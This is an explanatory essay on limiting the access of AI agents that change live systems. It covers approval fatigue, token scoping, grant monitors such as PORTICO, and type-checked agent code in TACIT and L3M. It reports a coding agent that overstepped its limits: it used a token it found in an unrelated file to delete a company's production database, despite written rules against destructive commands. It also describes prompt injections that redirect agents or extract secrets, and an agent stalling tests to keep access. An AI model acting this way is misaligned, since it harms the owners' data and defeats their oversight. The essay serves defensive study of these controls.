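*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents often work on things that can't be copied or held back. Its main example is a cluster, a group of machines that runs a company's services and is managed by a widely used program called Kubernetes. An agent repairing a fault changes a setting, watches how the services react and uses the result to choose its next step. If a layer holds the change back, the services don't react and the agent learns nothing. Testing the change on a second cluster wouldn't solve this, because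 the customers are using the first one. The same is true of live databases and other companies' services, so writes to all of these take effect immediately.

An outbox, which holds requests until the plan is complete, doesn't work when the plan depends on the reply to one of those requests. Suppose the clinic's scheduler also books scans through a hospital's website, and three of the clinic's own appointments have to move if the hospital has a place at two o'clock. The scheduler can't complete its plan until it knows whether the hospital accepts the booking. So the request has to go out first, and it may take the place from another patient.

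The objection is correct when an agent must see the effect of one write before choosing the next. It matters much less for reminders, letters and other messages that need no answer, and it doesn't apply to files on the clinic's own machines.

For live systems, Lyu and colleagues prepare to undo a change before making it. Every tool in CoAgent that changes something has three parts. The first saves the information needed to undo the change, the second makes the change, and the third can reverse it. For example, before deleting a database, the tool saves the database's structure and contents, because they couldn't be reconstructed afterwards. For actions that can't be reversed, such as sending emails and making payments, CoAgent makes the agent wait until every agent ahead of it in a fixed order has finished.

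A reverse restores stored data but doesn't undo everything that happened in between. If appointment 12 spends ten minutes in the wrong slot and the clinic posts a letter about it, moving the appointment back won't recall the letter. A reverse can also cause new damage. If the receptionist has since given the old slot to somebody else, moving appointment 12 back would put a fourth patient there. The clinic should therefore run a reverse through the same checks as any other change.

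Services can also make their own operations easier to undo. With delayed deletion, the delete command only hides the data, and a separate job erases it perhaps 30 days later. The agent must not be able to run that job or shorten the delay. Delayed deletion doesn't protect data that an agent overwrites unless the service also keeps old versions. In the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues studied, overwriting was slightly more common than deletion (44% versus 39%).

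The hospital could offer provisional bookings that lapse after 15 minutes unless the clinic confirms them. The scheduler would then get its answer before anyone had to commit. Kubernetes has a dry-run option that checks a change without applying it, but this catches only changes that the cluster would reject, and a harmful change can still pass its checks.

Lyu and colleagues tested whether agents sharing live data get in each other's way, not whether a limit on their changes holds. They ran pairs of agents on ten conflicting workloads, ten times each. With no coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. CoAgent notifies an agent when data changes after the agent has read it, and relies on the agent to repair its plan. With CoAgent, correctness was within about 5% of running the agents one after the other, and the work finished 1.4 times faster. The remaining errors came from agents that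 misjudged a notification.

A hostile agent could ignore the notifications. The reverses and the wait before emails don't depend on that agent's judgement, but they do depend on another model. When suitable tools are missing, CoAgent has a privileged agent write them and their reverses, so this privileged agent must be trusted.

### What a reviewer can check

Someone still has to decide whether to commit a staged batch, and people are poor at approving long series of requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company acknowledges that most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that people are careless.

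A more informative test used dangerous commands. According to the blog Hyrax, testers for Anthropic caught only 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic was arguing for that classifier, so an independent test would be useful. The classifier is also a model, so attackers can try to mislead it.

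Other studies found similar habits. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) studied 16 people, of whom three said they read prompts carefully and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of them. User review was a contributing factor in 105 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Experience seems to change how people supervise. Usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) show that experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

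Part of the problem is that most approval prompts in current products show one raw command line, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found. The paper found more informative previews, which show the changed text, only for direct file edits. Staging can provide such a preview for any command, because the command has already run in the layer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests also telling users whether they can recover from an action.

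Staging also replaces dozens of small decisions with one large one. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual prompts. People may read more carefully when they have fewer decisions to make, or they may disagree with plans more often than with commands.

Nobody can read a batch of 100,000 files, however, so a program has to reduce it first. For the letter program's upgrade, it could:

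- refuse the whole batch if it touches anything outside the letter program's folder
- refuse it if it deletes more than, say, 20 files (Cordon has a similar threshold)
- run the letter program's tests on the staged copy, with outgoing post switched off
- leave out files that the installer generated, and have a trusted machine rebuild them in isolation from the approved list of packages.

A person might then have a dozen files to read, with the settings and any scripts that start automatically listed first. The settings deserve the most time. In the YoloFS test, the agent read the overwritten settings, which were in the right place and looked plausible, and accepted them. Only somebody who knows how the clinic wants its letters sent would notice that the new defaults were wrong.

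The approval must apply to exactly the files the person read. Cordon lists the staged changes and commits them only if they still match the list. The originals may also have changed since the agent copied them, just as appointments can change after a snapshot. YoloFS leaves such conflicts to other tools, so the clinic would have to compare the current originals with the versions the agent copied.

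## How much access should an agent get, and when should it end?

Staging protects only against changes that pass through the staging layer. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, deleted the company's live production database with one request sent directly to its hosting provider, Railway.

### A token for domain names

PocketOS's founder, Crane, published the first account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, while the data was still missing. According to Crane, the agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. For that it needed an API token, a string that authorizes requests to a service, and it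 found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove domain names, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes and completed the deletion in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

Railway agrees with Crane about the call but not about the tokens. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to limit a token, so every token could do everything. Abdelwahab replied for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that customers could already limit a token to a single workspace, project or environment, and that outside apps could get finer permissions through a separate login system. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that the page for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

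Both may be partly right. Workspace, project and environment tokens are limited in where they work, but Abdelwahab mentions no limit on what they can do there. If the domain names belonged to the production system, as custom domains usually do, a token limited to production might still have deleted the production volume. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domain names.

The two accounts also differ about the backups. Crane believed the latest ones had been deleted with the volume, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. He restored a three-month-old copy and spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps off-site backups for disasters, and the agent's call had made the backups look unavailable. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered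 the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab says PocketOS got everything back. The damage therefore came to a few days of disruption, much less than Crane's first post suggested.

Crane also published the model's response when he asked why it had deleted the volume, which lists the safety rules the model had broken. The model generated this explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. It is consistent with Crane's statement that the agent was working under written rules against destructive commands, and those rules didn't stop the call.

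### Two days to notice

Railway already had a safeguard against accidental deletion, but only on its website. Customers could recover a volume for 48 hours after deleting it there, while deletions through the API took effect at once. Another user had deleted a volume through the API that same month, on 13 April. In the support thread, Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee told the user that the deletion was permanent and that the 48 hours applied only to the website.

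After the PocketOS incident, Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions through the API would also wait 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that the company now delays the deletion of backups as well. The wait is worth the inconvenience because nobody can shorten it, including an agent. It has already confused at least one customer. Railway's *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) records a complaint from August that every attempt to delete a volume had failed. Railway's support bot replied that one attempt had worked and that the volume would disappear after the 48 hours.

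The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion before the delay ends. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but if an agent deleted a little-used archive at five o'clock on a Friday, the clinic, closed for the weekend, would not find out until Monday. The delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon.

Delayed deletion also leaves the token as powerful as before. Railway recommends that agents connect through its MCP server instead, which uses short-lived tokens and asks the user to choose which workspaces and projects the agent can access. An agent can still use an approved tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

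### Why rights are set too wide

Often the service doesn't offer narrower access. Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, explains that anyone with a connection string for Prisma Postgres, a hosted database, can read and write the whole database. The database's owner can't limit the connection string to certain tables or make it read-only. If the clinic kept its record there, it couldn't give the scheduler a read-only login like the one described earlier.

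A credential meant for one job may also work for others, because its limits depend on every service that accepts it. In October 2026 an attacker stole a credential from the servers where Railway builds its customers' programs. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, write that Railway intended this credential only for completing builds. But an internal task-scheduling service accepted it as a trusted client's credential, and the attacker used that service to read stored records of other builds, including some of their secret settings.

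Owners may also grant too much access because it is hard to predict what a task will need. When a coding agent has to fix a bug, it becomes clear which files matter only after the agent has read some of them. If the owner grants too little, the agent stops halfway and somebody has to widen its access. Excess access usually causes no such trouble, so an owner who keeps getting interrupted has good reason to grant more than the task needs, much as users choose "Always Allow" to get rid of prompts.

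A monitor could avoid this guesswork by granting access only when the task calls for it, as Miller proposed, and taking it back afterwards.

### A grant that ends with its reason

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, describes a monitor of this kind called PORTICO, which sits between a coding agent's model and its tools. The title refers to a temporary right that stays usable after the reason for it has gone. Before a task starts, somebody writes a contract for it, and PORTICO turns the contract into a policy with four parts:

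P = (E₀, Γ, Λ, G)

- E₀ is the initial envelope, the set of files and operations that the agent may use from the start.
- Γ contains the grant rules, which list what else the agent may ask for and under what conditions.
- Λ contains the closure rules, which name the events that end a grant.
- G contains bans that no grant can override, such as a ban on network access.

In the paper's main example, the agent has to add an optional timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`. The contract allows the second file only on request.

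1. PORTICO offers the agent the API file, its test file and the command that runs the tests.
2. The agent tries to read `notes/packaging.md`. The contract forbids this, so PORTICO refuses.
3. The agent asks for access to the serialization file. A grant rule matches, so PORTICO creates one handle for reading the file and another for writing to it, and adds them to the agent's options for the next step. Nothing has touched the file yet.
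4. The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
5. The tests pass. PORTICO closes the grant and removes both handles from the agent's options.
6. The agent tries an old handle again, and PORTICO refuses before anything happens to the file.

At each step PORTICO works out afresh which rights are usable. In simplified form, the test for a right α is:

usable(α) = global_ok(α) ∧ phase_ok(α) ∧ (initial(α) ∨ live(α))

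The right must not violate any global ban, must fit the current phase of the task, and must belong to either the initial envelope or a grant that is still open. Closing a grant makes live(α) false, which has the same effect as switching off a caretaker, except that an event in the task triggers it.

A leaked PORTICO handle is much less dangerous than a leaked copy of Railway's token. Any program that found the token could use it, and it had no short expiry. A handle works only through PORTICO, within one task, for one file and one kind of operation, so a copy found on a disk a month later would be useless.

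The agent's own statements can't open or close a grant. If the model writes "subgoal complete", PORTICO logs the statement but doesn't act on it. It accepts results only from tests it launched, and otherwise relies on the program that runs the workflow or on an authenticated person. Reopening a closed grant requires a new event from one of these sources.

An agent can still delay the end of a grant. In the timeout example, it could leave the code broken so that the tests never pass, and keep access to the serialization file until the phase ended. A time limit would cap the delay.

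Closing a grant can't undo a read, and neither can discarding a YoloFS layer. Railway revoked the stolen build credential ten hours after the theft, but by then the attacker had used it to copy the company's internal source code. According to Cooper and colleagues, this helped the attacker find other ways in. If a write is already under way when the grant closes, PORTICO's guarantee holds only if the system checks the handle again immediately before the write takes effect. The version that Santos-Grueiro tested avoids this problem by handling one request at a time.

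### Ten refusals out of ten

To isolate the effect of ending grants, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that made the same grants at the same times but never ended them.

| | PORTICO | Same grants, never revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Late reads allowed | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Late writes carried out, fixed script | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Late effects carried out, live model | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

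In the live tests, the model used a handle properly once and was then told to use it again after the grant had closed. Two cases involved files, two involved Git, and two involved the network.

The results are completely clear, but they provide little evidence about risk. Like PatchBoard's zeros, they mainly confirm that the code works, since a system that never ends a grant will let that grant be used later. The numbers are very small, and Santos-Grueiro treats repeated runs as reproducibility checks, not as independent samples. He also says the follow-up tests don't estimate how often attacks would succeed.

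In a larger test of 17 scenarios, each run five times, the agent could reach forbidden resources. With full access, it broke the contract in every run. A fixed list of allowed operations reduced this to 82% of runs, and PORTICO reduced it to zero. But PORTICO used the same contract to decide what to block as the scoring program used to count violations, so a correct monitor was almost certain to score zero. On 14 tasks in real software projects, no system broke a contract, even the one with full access.

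Santos-Grueiro also tested whether it matters which options the model can see. He gave one version of PORTICO the same rules for execution but showed the model a much broader menu. Over 20 runs of four tasks, neither version carried out a forbidden action, but PORTICO blocked 84 forbidden requests with the broad menu and 67 with the narrow one. In a second check on eight other tasks, it blocked 39 with the broad menu and 48 with the narrow one. The limit held with either menu, but the evidence doesn't settle whether a model makes fewer forbidden requests when it sees fewer options.

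### Who may fill in which part of a grant

With PORTICO, a person must write down in advance what an agent may ask for. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) instead let a language model draft each grant during the task, so it matters where each detail in the draft comes from. In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets and open one issue (a report or request) in a named project on the code-hosting site GitHub. An attacker might hide text in a PDF instructing the agent to open the issue in the attacker's own project. Even without an attacker, the agent could mistake a table heading for the project's name.

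A list of allowed tools can't prevent this, since opening an issue is part of the agent's job. The IntentCap system instead assigns each part of a grant to one source.

| Source | What it may decide | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Goal, chosen objects, destinations, approvals | The two PDFs and the project `org/proj` |
| Workflow instructions | Procedure | Extract, save, report |
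| Tool's description | Form of the call, reach of its credentials | What an issue must contain |
| Results during the task | Observed values | Contents of the tables |

A grant then goes through the following steps.

1. IntentCap labels every input by its source. The user's message is one source, and whatever a tool returns is another.
2. It records the most that the user has authorized, based on the files, destinations and approvals in the request.
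3. A language model drafts a grant to open one issue in `org/proj`, which expires after its first use.
4. A checker made of ordinary code looks for the place in the user's request from which the draft copied the project's name. It finds one, so the issue can go ahead.

If the draft named the attacker's project, the checker would reject the draft because the request doesn't mention that project. The text of the issue may still come from the PDFs, because it doesn't affect where anything is sent.

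A grant can only be narrowed, never widened. The model that drafts it may pick one of the two PDFs or set an earlier expiry, but it can't add a destination or allow a second issue. The same rule applies if the agent passes part of the work to another agent, as with the regions in PatchOptic.

The drafting model is therefore outside the trusted base, unlike the Architect model in PatchBoard. The labelling is part of the trusted base, and the right label isn't always clear. If the user pastes an email into the request, for example, it's unclear whether the email's contents count as the user's own words. IntentCap is cautious and doesn't let pasted text determine a destination, so a user who pastes in a project's name may have to enter it separately.

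Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-related events from four existing tests of agents, and IntentCap accepted none that it should have refused. It also passed 2,554 of 2,556 checks on legitimate actions. When they merged the four sources into one, the checker accepted 3,593 (94%) of the 3,823 events it should have refused. This is good evidence that keeping the sources separate prevents these errors. But a replay can't show how an attacker would adapt, and Zheng and colleagues leave live attacks, delays and attempts to fool the labelling to future work.

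Narrowing access to what the user requested can't fix a request that was too broad. If a user selects every file in the company's shared folder, a grant covering all of them is still allowed.

### When a wider permission breaks a task

Owners revise permissions as their needs change. Adding a permission can allow too much, but *Agenra* shows that it can also stop legitimate work if permissions run out with use. Suppose an agent has to delete files A and B once each, and the monitor counts each deletion against the first permission on its list that fits and still has uses left.

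- Permission 1 allows one deletion of B, and permission 2 one deletion of A. The agent deletes A under permission 2 and B under permission 1.
- The owner then widens permission 1 to cover either file. Now the deletion of A uses up permission 1. Only permission 2 remains, and it doesn't cover B, so the monitor refuses the second deletion.

The wider policy also allows the agent to delete A twice, which the owner meant to rule out. One harmless-looking edit has both allowed this and blocked the intended task.

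A better rule for choosing which permission to use can't always prevent this. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and each allows one use. When the agent requests A, the monitor has to count it against one of the two permissions before the agent has requested B or C. If it picks the first, the agent can't go on to B, and if it picks the second, the agent can't go on to C.

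*Agenra* therefore checks whether every sequence of calls that the old policy P allowed is still possible under the new policy P′:

Allowed(P) ⊆ Allowed(P′)

A new policy can pass this check and still be unsafe, so the owner has to check separately that nothing forbidden has become possible. In the main example, an agent may send the public part of a confidential report to Alice once, after a reviewer has approved the message. Raising the limit to two sends preserves every old workflow, so the revision passes, but the agent can now send a second message if the reviewer approves that one too. Raising the limit on address look-ups instead would let the agent confirm Alice's address again without allowing another message.

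The researchers wrote 51 revisions to test the check. It approved all 21 that preserved the old workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. It also approved a real change by the app builder Dyad, which raised its agent's quota from five free messages to ten. The researchers note that Agenra does not match Dyad exactly, because Dyad returns a message to the quota if sending fails and Agenra does not.

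Agenra counts failed attempts against the agent's limit because a message may have gone out even though the tool reported an error. This is safer when a duplicate would do harm. But if the mail server is down for a minute, the agent uses up its only permitted send, and the report doesn't go out until somebody grants another.

### What tight limits cost

Santos-Grueiro measured this cost on 37 coding tasks, with five runs of each, many of which required files outside the initial envelope.

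| | Tasks completed | Runs within the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of allowed operations | 97% | 92% |
| PORTICO with grants | 87% | 100% |
| Initial envelope only | 21% | 100% |

The bottom row shows the results when an owner grants the minimum and never adds to it. Further grants recover most of the lost work, but for every hundred runs PORTICO still leaves about ten more unfinished than the fixed list does, and prevents about eight from going outside the contract. That tradeoff is well worth making if a violation could delete a production database, but not if a violation means reading one extra file and an unfinished task means that somebody tries again.

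The balance was better in 14 further tasks that surrounded the agent with hostile or misleading text. Both systems completed every run, but 30% of the fixed-list runs broke the contract and none of the PORTICO runs did.

Taking rights back can stop an agent from finishing its task. In a supplementary set of 42 tests on real projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31, while a system that kept every grant open until the end succeeded in all 42. Some contracts closed a grant too early or offered no way to renew it, and sometimes the model didn't ask for a new one. The remedy is better contracts, but Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long they take to write. Each grant also adds a step, because the handles appear only at the agent's next step.

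Agenra's running checks are quick, with workflows of three to five calls taking about one to three milliseconds, including the tools. In trials with live models, the guard didn't reduce the number of tasks completed in clean runs, but it didn't help the models complete tasks under attack either. The open model Qwen completed all five clean deliveries with or without a guard. Under a set of fixed attacks, it sent out the confidential report in 15 of 20 unguarded runs and in none of the guarded ones, but it delivered Alice's summary in only 5 of 20 runs with the guard and 5 of 20 without it. These trials used an earlier policy that didn't require the reviewer's approval.

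When a patient cancels, the clinic's booking program might reasonably open a grant for that day's appointments and close it when a patch commits. The grant would also need a time limit, say ten minutes, in case no patch passes the checks. Allowing only one attempt would be too strict, because the receptionist may move an appointment while the scheduler is working, and the scheduler's patch would then be refused through nobody's fault. Three attempts would cover most such conflicts, and if the third fails, the receptionist can fill the gap by hand.

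## Can a limit be proved to hold against code nobody has seen?

The clinic can test its limits against the current scheduler, but the supplier may replace the model next month. A proof can cover every later version too, because it depends on what the clinic's own code allows, not on what the scheduler is likely to do.

*Reasoning about External Calls* (Drossopoulou, Mackay and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when trusted code calls unknown code and waits for it to return. Until it returns, the unknown code can do anything its references allow, including calling back into the trusted code. Whoever writes the trusted code has to know what may have changed during the call. This problem arises each time the clinic's booking program calls the scheduler.

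### A shop that hands over its account

Their example is a shop with an account. Anyone who holds a reference to the account can pay money into it. To take money out, a caller also needs the account's key, which is an object that nobody can forge. The shop sells things like this:

```
buy(buyer, item):
    price = item.price
    old = this.account.balance
    buyer.pay(this.account, price)      # calls unknown code
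    if this.account.balance == old + price:
        this.send(buyer, item)
    else:
        buyer.tell("you have not paid me")
```

The shop's programmer has never seen the buyer's `pay` method, which may pay the price or do nothing. The method can't empty the account if the buyer has no way to get the key and the shop's code never gives the key to outsiders and lets money out only for a caller that has it.

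The difficult part is defining "no way to get the key". The rule can't be that nobody outside the shop has it, because the owner has to be able to withdraw money. The researchers therefore consider only the objects that the running call can reach by following references. An object *k* is protected from an object *o*, written ⟨k⟩ ↔ o, if:

k ≠ o, and x.f ≠ k for every external object x reachable from o and every field f of x

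This means that *o* is not the key, and no external object reachable from *o* has the key in a field. The shop's own objects may hold the key because their fields are private. The shorter form ⟨k⟩ means that *k* is currently protected. No external object the running call can reach holds *k*, and if the running code is external, none of its variables contains *k*.

A scoped invariant is a condition that, if it holds while outside code is running, will hold whenever outside code runs until the current call returns. The shop needs this one:

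∀ a: Account, n: int. { ⟨a.key⟩ ∧ a.balance ≥ n }

So if an account's key is protected and its balance is at least *n* when a program calls outside code, both conditions will hold until the call returns. The owner's program may then use the key again. If the conditions had to hold forever, the account would be useless because nobody could ever withdraw anything.

The proof for the call to `pay` goes as follows.

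1. Before the call, the key is protected from the buyer. This is an assumption, and the shop gets no guarantee if the buyer already has the key.
2. The shop passes `pay` the account and the price. The price is a number, and the account leads only to the shop's own objects, so the key is protected from both.
3. `pay` can reach only what the buyer and these two arguments lead to. The key is therefore protected when `pay` starts, even if the shop keeps a list of clients and one of them holds the key. `buy` can reach that client, but `pay` can't.
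4. The scoped invariant now applies, with *n* as the balance before the call. The balance can't be lower when `pay` returns.

None of these steps requires examining the code inside `pay`. Somebody must still prove that every public method in the shop's module preserves the invariant, but that job is limited because the shop's programmers wrote all those methods. Drossopoulou and colleagues proved that their rules of reasoning are sound, and checked the shop's proof with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

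### One careless method

Two of the account's methods matter here:

```
transfer(dest, k, amount):      # amount is never negative
    if k == this.key:
        this.balance -= amount
        dest.balance += amount

set(k):
    if this.key == null: this.key = k
```

Suppose a programmer shortens `set` to the single line `this.key = k`, so that the owner can replace a lost key. The buyer can now run this inside `pay`:

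```
k = new Key
account.set(k)
account.transfer(myAccount, k, 1000)
```

The buyer doesn't need the old key. `transfer` still checks the key correctly, so a reviewer who read only that method would find nothing wrong. The proof fails at `set`, because the account's key is protected before the call but held by the buyer afterwards.

A third version of `set`, which requires the existing key before replacing it, is safe. The original version is safe only once a key exists, so the shop has to set one before it shows the account to anybody. The comment on `amount` also matters, because if `transfer` accepted negative amounts, a buyer could use their own key to take 1,000 from the shop by transferring −1,000 to it from their own account.

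Most program proofs describe what is true before and after a piece of code runs. That isn't enough when outside code runs in the middle. Imagine a method that passes the key to an outsider and then replaces it with a new one. The key is protected again when the method returns, but the outsider could have emptied the account by then. Drossopoulou and colleagues therefore write their claims in four parts:

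{A} code {A′} ‖ {A″}

If A is true at the start, A′ is true at the end, and A″ is true whenever outside code is running in between.

Even a valid proof covers only the property it states. Suppose the buyer also has a reference to the shop, the shop's balance is 100, and two items cost 10 each. The buyer orders the first item. The shop records the balance of 100 and calls `pay`, but instead of paying, the buyer orders the second item. The shop records 100 again and calls `pay` again, and this time the buyer pays 10. Both checks pass because the balance is 110, as expected, so the shop sends two items for the price of one. The theorem still holds because the balance never fell, but it doesn't protect the stock.

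### A question with no general answer

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) showed that no program can determine, for every set of access rules, whether a user or program could ever gain a given right it should not have.

They described a system by its access matrix, the table of who may do what, and a list of commands that change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then carries out a fixed series of steps. A step can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a row or column. For example, this command lets a file's owner share it:

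```
command CONFER_read(owner, friend, file)
    if own in (owner, file)
    then enter read into (friend, file)
```

A right leaks if some sequence of commands enters it in a cell that didn't contain it. Commands can keep adding rows and columns, so the table can serve as a computer's memory. The proof constructs commands that simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A chain of subjects represents the machine's tape, and the rights in the table record the symbols on it. A particular right leaks only if the machine reaches a chosen final state, and no algorithm can determine for every machine whether it will.

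A particular system can still be proved safe. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, give an example in which only one command can grant the right to read, and only a subject that already has that right can use the command. No subject has the right at the start, so none can ever get it.

Restricting the commands can make the question answerable for a whole class of systems. If nobody can add rows or columns, the table has a finite number of possible states. The clinic's table has three rows, three columns and two rights (read and write), which makes 18 yes-or-no entries and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 states, few enough for a computer to check them all.

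Harrison and colleagues also found an algorithm for systems in which every command performs a single step. But a command in such a system can't both create a file and record its owner, and they admitted that these systems are "not terribly realistic". According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a more specific system in the same year, for which the question can be answered in time proportional to the system's size. In that system, subjects can pass rights only along existing links, much as objects pass references. The course reading list *The safety problem in access control* includes Sandhu's 1988 work on "acyclic attenuating schemes". Roughly, these forbid circular chains of creation between kinds of subject and give a new subject no more rights than its creator.

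The shop's proof avoids the problem in another way, by having a person supply the invariant so that the rules of reasoning only have to confirm it. If the rules can't confirm it, the code may still be safe. Drossopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that protection is stricter than the condition they want, which is that the outsider will never get the key. Compilers also reject some safe programs so that they can reliably reject unsafe ones.

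### Code that the compiler rejects

The shop's proof works without examining the unknown code. If that code arrives as text, a compiler can also check it before it runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a tool server built to do this for AI agents. The agent writes a short program in Scala instead of calling tools one at a time, and TACIT runs the program only if the compiler accepts it.

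The C# dialect described earlier labels references by whether they allow writing. TACIT uses an experimental Scala feature that records in a function's type which capabilities the function uses. A function of type `String -> Int` turns text into a number and uses no capabilities, so it can't write a file or send a message. If it used a file `f`, its type would be `String ->{f} Int`.

TACIT puts secret data in a wrapper called `Classified`. The wrapper's `map` method applies a function to the secret and wraps the result, but it accepts only functions that use no capabilities. Suppose the agent may write to a file called `out`:

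```
val secret = readClassified("key.txt")
secret.map(s => s.length)                 // accepted
secret.map(s => { out.write(s); s })      // rejected
```

The first function only counts characters. The second uses `out`, so its type is `String ->{out} String`, and the compiler rejects the program. The agent may still write other things to `out`, but not inside a function that receives the secret.

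Types can also control how long a right to write lasts. Here the agent gets temporary access to a folder and tries to keep it:

```
val later = requestFileSystem("/work"): fs =>
  () => fs.access("day.txt").write("changed")
later()                                   // rejected
```

The folder capability `fs` should exist only inside the block, but the block returns a function that still uses it. The compiler detects this from the function's type, so TACIT rejects the program before it runs. The caretaker described earlier instead cuts off access while a program is running.

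While the program runs, TACIT's library checks whether a file lies inside `/work`, as an ordinary monitor would. The compiler doesn't check this. The clinic would likewise need ordinary code to check whether slot 9 is full.

Scala has features that could defeat these types, such as reflection and unchecked casts. An unchecked cast tells the compiler to treat a value as having a different type. TACIT compiles the agent's code in a restricted mode that forbids such features.

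### Secrets and unwanted changes

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a small software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user asked for secrets directly or posed as someone entitled to them. They ran each of two models through all 131 trials, once with the typed wrapper and once without it.

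| | With typed protection | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trials with no leak | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, trials with no leak | 100% | 91.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ordinary tasks completed | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5, ordinary tasks completed | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Without the wrapper, Sonnet leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax in 11. Eight of MiniMax's leaks came in the 11 trials in which the user asked for secrets. Sonnet resisted every injection even without the wrapper, so the wrapper's benefit depended heavily on the model.

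The protection didn't reduce task success, but it probably didn't cause Sonnet's large improvement. The researchers suspect their set-up lowered Sonnet's unprotected score, because Sonnet often ran out of turns or time and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

This test measured leaks, not unwanted writes. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output, so an agent could have overwritten a file it was allowed to change and still passed. The 100% result is good evidence that the wrapper keeps secrets in, but not that it prevents harmful changes.

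A separate test with AgentDojo comes closer to measuring harmful changes. AgentDojo simulates banking, office work, Slack and travel booking, and its injections are meant to make the agent do what an attacker wants. Two models each faced 963 attacks through TACIT, and only one attack counted as successful. The agent booked the hotel the user had chosen, but its answer quoted reviews in which the attacker had recommended another hotel. AgentDojo counted this as a success because the other hotel's name appeared in the answer.

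The published comparison is with CaMeL, a defence that tracks where each piece of data came from. It doesn't include an unprotected agent, so it doesn't show how many attacks the models would have resisted without a defence. Types also can't stop every unwanted action. If the user's task requires payments, the compiler will accept a payment to an attacker as well as one to a landlord, unless the library assigns them different types.

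The researchers say TACIT completed a share of tasks comparable to CaMeL's, which seems generous. With OpenAI's o4-mini, TACIT completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in all four areas, including 53% of the office tasks against CaMeL's 81%. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the results were mixed.

Writing Scala did not seem to hold agents back. On simulated customer service, three models did slightly better with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. In those tests, no model had to rewrite more than 8% of its programs after a compiler error. On real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it.

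### What L3M proves about a tool call

TACIT's compiler checks the agent's code, but the library that carries out the agent's requests could still contain mistakes. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) tried to prove some of the software surrounding an agent correct. They built an agent system at Amazon in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs about programs.

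The researchers assume that a prompt injection has succeeded and the model will do whatever the attacker wants. The agent's grant is supposed to limit the damage. When the agent starts, L3M creates a token for each kind of access in the grant, such as writing to certain folders or contacting certain websites. Code has to supply the right token to perform an operation, and ordinary code can't make new tokens. An agent may write its own tools in Lean, but each tool's type lists the kinds of operation the tool uses. The tool receives only tokens that the agent already has.

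Each of the main theorems covers one check and relies on something else for the rest.

| What L3M proves | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|
| A file tool can't name a path that climbs out of the agent's folders | A separate check handles symbolic links when the tool runs |
| A new agent's grant is no wider than its parent's | A person can widen the grant later |
| L3M creates no token that the grant doesn't allow | Checks during the build, not a proof, prevent forged tokens |
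| Undoing a recorded edit restores the old content | Git must return the data that L3M stored in it |
| A tool written by an agent directly names only approved parts of Lean | The researchers trust Lean's loading process and the code behind those parts |

Formal proof helped make one of these claims precise. In L3M, a child agent gets access to its parent's own Git branches, which the parent's recorded grant doesn't list. A descendant's grant can therefore exceed the first agent's recorded grant, even when every new agent's grant fits within its parent's. The researchers proved this with a counterexample, then proved a corrected rule that includes those branches. An informal review could easily have missed the exception.

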